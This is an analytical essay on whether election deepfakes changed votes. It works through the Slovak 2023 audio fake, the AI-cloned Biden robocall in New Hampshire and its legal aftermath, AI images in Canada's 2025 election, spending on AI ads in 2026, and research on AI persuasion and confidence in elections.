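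AFP counted more than 100,000 views on Facebook and another 30,000 from one viral post on Instagram. The Dial reports these figures as numbers of people, but the same user may play a clip twice or see it on both platforms. Even if 130,000 different voters saw it, 57% of them would have had to switch from PS to Smer for the recording to decide the election. If it had instead led PS voters to stay home, 114% of the 130,000 would have had to do so, which is impossible.

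The 57% figure is too generous because most of the audience would not have voted for PS anyway. If the clip did cause those 73,941 switches, PS would have won about a fifth of the vote without it. A fifth of the audience of 130,000 is 26,000 people. If all of them had switched to Smer, they would have accounted for 52,000 votes of the margin, or about a third of it, since each switch takes one vote from PS and adds one to Smer. The audience may have included even fewer PS supporters, because many people came across the clip through Harabin, Marček and their followers.

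But the real audience was certainly larger than AFP's figures. Milo said his centre saw "just the tip of the iceberg" because it had no access to closed groups, and he later estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had seen posts with the audio. Nobody counted the emails. Kőváry Sólymos found only 20 relevant posts with the monitoring tool CrowdTangle, but it did not cover the personal Facebook profiles where most of the sharing took place. Even if the clip reached 500,000 voters, including 100,000 PS supporters, almost three quarters of those supporters would have had to switch to Smer for it to have decided the election.

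Smer also needed coalition partners to govern. It joined with Hlas, a party that had split from it, and the Slovak National Party (SNS). Together they held 79 of the 150 seats, and with four fewer they would have had no majority. Applying the seat formula to the official totals shows that about 50,000 voters switching from PS to Smer would have been enough to create that majority. This is fewer than the 73,941 switches needed to change who came first, but almost twice the 26,000 PS supporters in AFP's counted audience.

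A much smaller shift could have decided whether SNS entered parliament. A party needs 5% of the vote, and SNS exceeded that by only about 18,600 votes. Without SNS in parliament, Smer and Hlas would have had about 73 seats and would have needed another partner. For the clip to have put SNS over 5%, it would have had to win the party roughly one vote for every seven views that AFP counted. There is no sign of this in the polls. SNS averaged 5.7% in the six surveys before the clip and won 5.6% of the vote.

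### What experiments add

The arithmetic doesn't show how many listeners a single fake can persuade. In an early experiment with 278 people, Dobber and colleagues (2020) showed some participants a deepfake video in which a Dutch Christian Democrat seemed to joke about the crucifixion. Those participants thought worse of the politician than a control group did, but no worse of his party, except in a small subgroup that the researchers had expected to find the joke especially offensive. The difference between attitudes to a politician and to his party matters in Slovakia because people there vote for party lists.

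Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. About 16% were deceived and a third were unsure what to think. That uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

In a larger American study by Barari, Lucas and Munger, published in the Journal of Politics in 2025, participants learned of an invented political scandal through a deepfake video, a fake audio recording or a written report. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but the audio and the text were about as convincing. If the same was true in Slovakia, the transcript in the chain emails may have misled voters as much as the cloned voices did.

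These rates can replace the guesswork in the Slovak calculation, but only roughly, because the fakes and audiences were different. The generous audience estimate of 500,000 included 100,000 PS supporters. If half of them believed the clip and every believer switched to Smer, that would make 50,000 switches, still well short of 73,941. At Vaccari and Chadwick's rate of 16%, there would be 16,000. In practice, many believers would have stayed with PS or chosen a party other than Smer. The experiments measured opinions shortly after a single viewing and did not track how participants voted.

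They also chose who saw the fake, which a forger on Telegram mostly cannot do. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (Ó Fathaigh, Dobber and colleagues, 2021) warned that a foreign government could combine deepfakes with targeted advertising to send the "right" message to the "right" person. For the Slovak clip, that person would have been someone who planned to vote for PS but had doubts. There is no sign that anyone aimed it at such people, and its best-known distributors were pro-Kremlin politicians whose followers were unlikely to be considering PS.

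### Why Fico won, and what that leaves unexplained

*Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) traces Fico's victory to causes much older than the clip. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media accounts had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, and had cast doubt on the elections of 2019 and 2020. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted the government before the 2023 vote, and over half believed false stories about election manipulation. In a 2020 survey, almost four in five called Russia a traditional Slavic brother. The war had brought Slovakia many refugees and an energy shock, and support for Ukraine was declining.

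The movement of voters between elections fits this account. *Mobile Voters* (Gyárfášová, Hlatky and Slosiarik, 2024) used an exit poll of 19,945 people, weighted to correct the make-up of the sample, to compare their 2023 votes with the votes they remembered casting in 2020. About 13.3% of voters had moved from the centre-right parties to the nationalist and left-wing bloc that included Smer, while only 1.8% had moved the other way. In an electorate of three million, 13.3% is nearly 400,000 people, three times the number of views that AFP counted. *Mobile Voters* attributes the shift mainly to anger at a chaotic government. Smer also won back people who had not voted in 2020.

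But the same study found that more than half of the voters had changed party since 2020, and that the most common reason people gave for their choice was that a party was the "lesser evil". A well-timed fake could matter in a close race when voters are so loosely attached to parties. Long-term causes explain why Smer was strong in September, but they don't rule out a small additional effect from the recording in the last two days.

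De Nadal and Jančárik think some critics of the panic over fake news have overcorrected by defining its effects so narrowly that any result looks marginal. Studies that find little exposure to misinformation often cover a few countries with more trusted media than Slovakia's, and cannot measure what circulates in private messaging groups. A small audience may also have disproportionate political influence.

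De Nadal and Jančárik are most persuasive on the role of politicians. Fico did not comment on the clip, but Harabin and Marček gave it an audience, and Marček wrote that he had no doubt it was real. Vouching for a fake is the reverse of the liar's dividend, in which a politician dismisses a genuine recording as fake. An endorsement from a well-known person may affect belief more than the quality of the forgery does, although nobody tested this in Slovakia. De Nadal and Jančárik call Slovakia's distrust fertile ground for the deepfake, but many of the people readiest to believe the clip were probably never going to vote for PS.

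The clip might have done more harm if PS had won, because it portrayed the party as stealing an election and Fico's supporters could have cited it as a reason to reject the result. Smer won, so they had no reason to do that. The clip may still have damaged trust in elections, but nobody can tell without a survey of its listeners. Slovaks' confidence in public institutions rose after the vote, but critics attribute this to growing support for Fico's government, so the rise is weak evidence about how the clip affected the people who heard it.

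## Did the fake Biden robocall keep voters home, and what have later elections shown?

The Biden robocall is the only one of the three fakes whose author and exact number of calls are known. On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, the robocall used an imitation of President Biden's voice to advise thousands of likely Democratic voters not to vote in it. The call cannot have changed who won, but it is still unknown whether it kept anyone home.

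### From script to recording in 76 minutes

Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of campaign experience, wrote the script. It included "malarkey", a word Biden is known for, and the line "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." People who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, fined Kramer, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) uses his emails to reconstruct how the recording was made. He sent out the script at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. Paul Carpenter, a street magician from New Orleans, made them. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), a brief from the League of Women Voters, a voting organisation that sued Kramer, Carpenter used publicly available software from the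 company ElevenLabs. Generating the audio cost him $1, and Kramer's father paid him $150 for it.

Kramer also had his contractors falsify the caller ID so that the calls appeared to come from Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. He found her mobile number in a campaign finance filing. Sullivan was treasurer of a group asking Democrats to write in Biden's name, which was not on the ballot because the national party had moved New Hampshire from its early place in the calendar and the state voted early anyway. Phone companies have a system for catching false caller IDs, called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the company that puts a call on the network attaches a digital signature indicating whether the caller has the right to use the number. Lingo Telecom signed some of Kramer's calls as though he had the right to use Sullivan's.

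### A warning, or a dirty trick?

Kramer says he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI. At his trial, he testified that he had made it his New Year's resolution to act, and called the robocall "my one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Prosecutors described the calls as an attack on the integrity of the primary and alleged that the message suggested people who voted that Tuesday could not vote in November.

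Kramer told investigators that he chose Sullivan for her contacts in the media, which supports his account. But his later conduct suggests that he did not want to be found out. The morning after the calls, he texted Carpenter a news story about them with the word "Shhhhhhh", and Carpenter says Kramer told him to delete their emails. Kramer admitted responsibility a month later, only after Carpenter had gone to NBC News. Carpenter also says that Kramer first asked him about cloning Biden's voice in November, which fits badly with Kramer's account of a New Year's resolution. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden in the primary. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, and Kramer says it knew nothing.

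Kramer was an American consultant, and there is no sign that a foreign state was involved. Whatever his motive, this counts against calling the robocall warfare, except under the broadest definitions.

### At most 9,581 voters

According to the FCC, Kramer's contractors had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening, counting every call whether or not anyone listened. Kramer said he had targeted 5,000 people, and both numbers may be right if the system dialled many people twice. At most, the calls could have lost Biden 9,581 votes, if every call reached a different person who had planned to vote for him and then stayed home.

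NHPR's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024) gives Biden more than 79,000 write-in votes. An early count in AllSides' *Voter turnout for New Hampshire primary exceeds secretary of state prediction* (2024) puts the Democratic total at 121,152 ballots. That leaves about 42,000 for everyone else, so Biden beat all his rivals combined by almost 37,000 votes. The 9,581 missing supporters would have raised that margin to about 46,000. Even if all the missing voters had supported a single rival, which is very unlikely for this list, Biden would still have won comfortably.

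Under the same assumption, the calls reduced the number of Democratic ballots by at most 7.3%. New Hampshire's secretary of state had predicted 88,000 ballots, and turnout exceeded that by more than 33,000, over three times the number of calls. The high turnout doesn't show that the robocall failed, because a forecast with an error that large is too inaccurate to tell whether the calls kept a few thousand voters home.

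These figures limit how much the robocall could have affected the result, but they don't measure how many people it deterred, and are consistent with both zero and 5,000. The true limit could be slightly higher, because a couple may have listened to one voicemail together or repeated the message to a neighbour.

There is a little evidence about whether recipients believed the call. Sullivan received 11 calls from strangers by about eight o'clock that evening. When she rang one of them back, the woman said that President Biden had phoned her and that she wanted to come off the list. Nobody recorded whether she voted. Three other recipients joined the League's lawsuit. They recognised Biden's voice at once and became suspicious only when it told them not to vote. All three voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). But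 they were experienced voters or active in politics, and someone who had fallen for the hoax might have been reluctant to say so in court.

The recorded reactions came from people trying to undo the damage. Sullivan left a restaurant and spent the rest of that evening and all the next day correcting the message. The League diverted staff and money to reassure voters. Lost time counts as action under the five questions, but it is a much smaller harm than voters staying home, which Kramer's script encouraged.

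A researcher with the call log could still look for missing voters by comparing 2024 turnout among the people called with turnout among similar people who weren't called. Records of who voted in a past primary evidently exist, since Kramer's contact list was titled "New Hampshire DEM FEB 2020 Presidential voters". If each group had 5,000 people and about half of them normally voted, chance alone could easily produce a gap of two percentage points, or 100 people. The comparison would probably miss an effect smaller than about that size, but it would easily detect an effect of 1,000 people. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

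### A fine, a lawsuit and an acquittal

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC confirmed that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover AI-generated voices, so callers generally need the recipient's consent before using one. The docket number shows that the FCC had opened the proceeding in 2023, although Kramer has said that the rules would never have changed without him.

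The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because it considered the case serious. Fortune reported that this was the first fine the FCC had proposed over generative AI. But the offence was the false caller ID, so Kramer would have broken the same law with a human impressionist. Lingo settled for $1 million, but Kramer has refused to pay.

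In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His defence argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll without the national party's approval. It also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared his candidacy in the state. Neither argument depended on how voters responded, so jurors who accepted both would have had to acquit him even if his calls had kept thousands of people at home.

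Kramer lost the League's civil case, but the ruling doesn't show whether the robocall kept anyone home. He never appeared in court, so the judge could treat the League's factual claims as true without a trial. The Voting Rights Act, one of the laws at issue, also forbids attempts to intimidate voters, even unsuccessful ones. The court's report recommended $7,500 for each of the three voters, which is $2,500 under telephone and state election laws, tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. The judge awarded that sum and banned him from similar conduct nationwide, according to Insurance Journal (2025), which also reported that he planned to defy the order. The FCC had to show that Kramer intended to deceive voters, but not that any voter relied on the lie, and the jury could also reach its verdict without determining whether anyone stayed home.

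### AI images in Canada's 2025 election

Kramer needed a magician's help to make one recording, but a year later any social media user could generate a realistic political image. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, the week of the federal election. They checked each image with a neural network they had trained on more than five million real and generated pictures. It flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated, with the highest share on X (7.9%).

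The team had tested the detector on 1,220 images from the same platforms. It correctly passed 99.2% of the real images and caught 77.9% of the fakes. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that they undercounted the generated images, and a rough correction supports this. If those error rates held for the whole collection, about 6.6% of the images would be generated. But about one in eight of the flagged images would be real, because real images are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

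"Deepfake" also has a broader meaning in this study than in most discussions of election interference, covering any AI-generated image, including memes, artwork and simple logo edits. Just under half of the flagged images were non-political or benign. A second AI model sorted the images by apparent purpose, and the categories counted as harmful included defamation, conspiracy theories and hatred. Right-leaning accounts posted flagged images more often than left-leaning ones (9.2% against 3.9%), but part of the gap arose because most of the right-leaning accounts were on X, where such images were more common across the political spectrum.

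Few people saw the flagged images, which received only 0.5% of the views on X. Politically harmful ones received 0.1%. Since flagged images made up 7.9% of the image posts, they averaged about a seventeenth as many views as other images. Most of the accounts that posted many of them had small followings. But realistic fakes that resembled news photographs, though rare, drew more views than most other political categories. Livernoche and colleagues think that a few credible fabrications are a greater danger than many crude ones.

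The study is good evidence that AI images did not dominate the campaign on X. It is much weaker evidence about fakes like Kramer's or the Slovak recording, because it did not cover audio, video, phone calls or private messages. It also measured the images' reach, not whether people believed them.

### $187 million of advertising

American campaigns used AI far more heavily in the November 2026 midterms than in 2024. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that this spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 total. The multiple is so large partly because campaigns spent so little in 2024, at most about $62,000 by these figures. Groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind about 90% of the ads.

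Much of this advertising had little in common with the robocall. Some campaigns used AI to generate street scenes instead of buying stock footage, which does not mislead viewers about what a politician has said. Others made deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

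That percentage is not a rate of deception. An unlabelled AI-generated street scene counts as undisclosed but is mostly harmless, while a deepfake with a small label in the corner may still leave viewers with a false idea of what a candidate said. To count deceptive ads, researchers would have to check each one for deepfakes.

A month after the vote, nobody appears to have published an estimate of how these ads affected it. Spending is even weaker evidence of an effect than reach, because it shows only what a campaign paid to be seen. Simply comparing races with many AI ads to races with few would not settle the question either, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close result. A narrow margin might therefore be the reason for the ads rather than their result.

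### Do fakes reduce confidence in elections?

Even if no single fake moves votes, a steady supply of them could make people doubt elections in general. In *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Julien Labarre and Pierce Christoffersen (2026) report two surveys of American adults, with 1,003 and 1,059 respondents. In both, people who reported more often seeing campaign material they suspected was synthetic had less confidence in the election. The paper came out in October 2026, but the surveys date from during and after the 2024 presidential election, so they don't cover the midterms.

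Fakes could explain the correlation by reducing confidence in the election. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who already thinks the election is crooked has more reason to suspect that an ad is fake. A third factor, such as general distrust of institutions, could produce both answers. Respondents answered only once, so the surveys cannot show whether suspicion of ads or doubt about the election came first.

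They also measured what people thought they had seen, so a respondent who mistook a genuine but badly lit video for a deepfake would count as exposed. The more convincing a deepfake was, the less likely its viewers would be to report having seen one. If suspicion lowers confidence, publicity about deepfakes could also lower it, even among people who have never seen one. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to see labelled fakes, read news about fakes or see neither, and then asking them all about their confidence in the next election.

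### Changing minds and changing behaviour

The experiments that helped to estimate the effect of the Slovak recording measured opinions, on the assumption that a change of opinion roughly predicts a change in behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that assumption. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults were randomly assigned to talk with an AI model about either a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, or something neutral. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average, and participants could then go to a separate website and sign the petition with their name and email address.

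The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people somewhat more favourable to the petitions. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was the most effective of eight strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

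Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on behaviour, but they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderately strong correlation. The result is a good reason not to infer behaviour from an opinion survey, though it does not prove that opinions and behaviour are unrelated.

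The 19.7 points also should not be applied to deepfakes. The participants were paid to hold a conversation in which the model could answer their objections, whereas Kramer's recording played for well under a minute to people who could hang up. Persuading supporters to sign a petition, which takes little effort, is also different from persuading them not to vote.

The finding about supporters still matters for the robocall, which was aimed at people who already favoured Biden. The recorded voice asked them to stay at home on Tuesday and did not try to lower their opinion of him. Even if all of them had stayed home because of the call, a survey of their opinions of Biden might have found no change.
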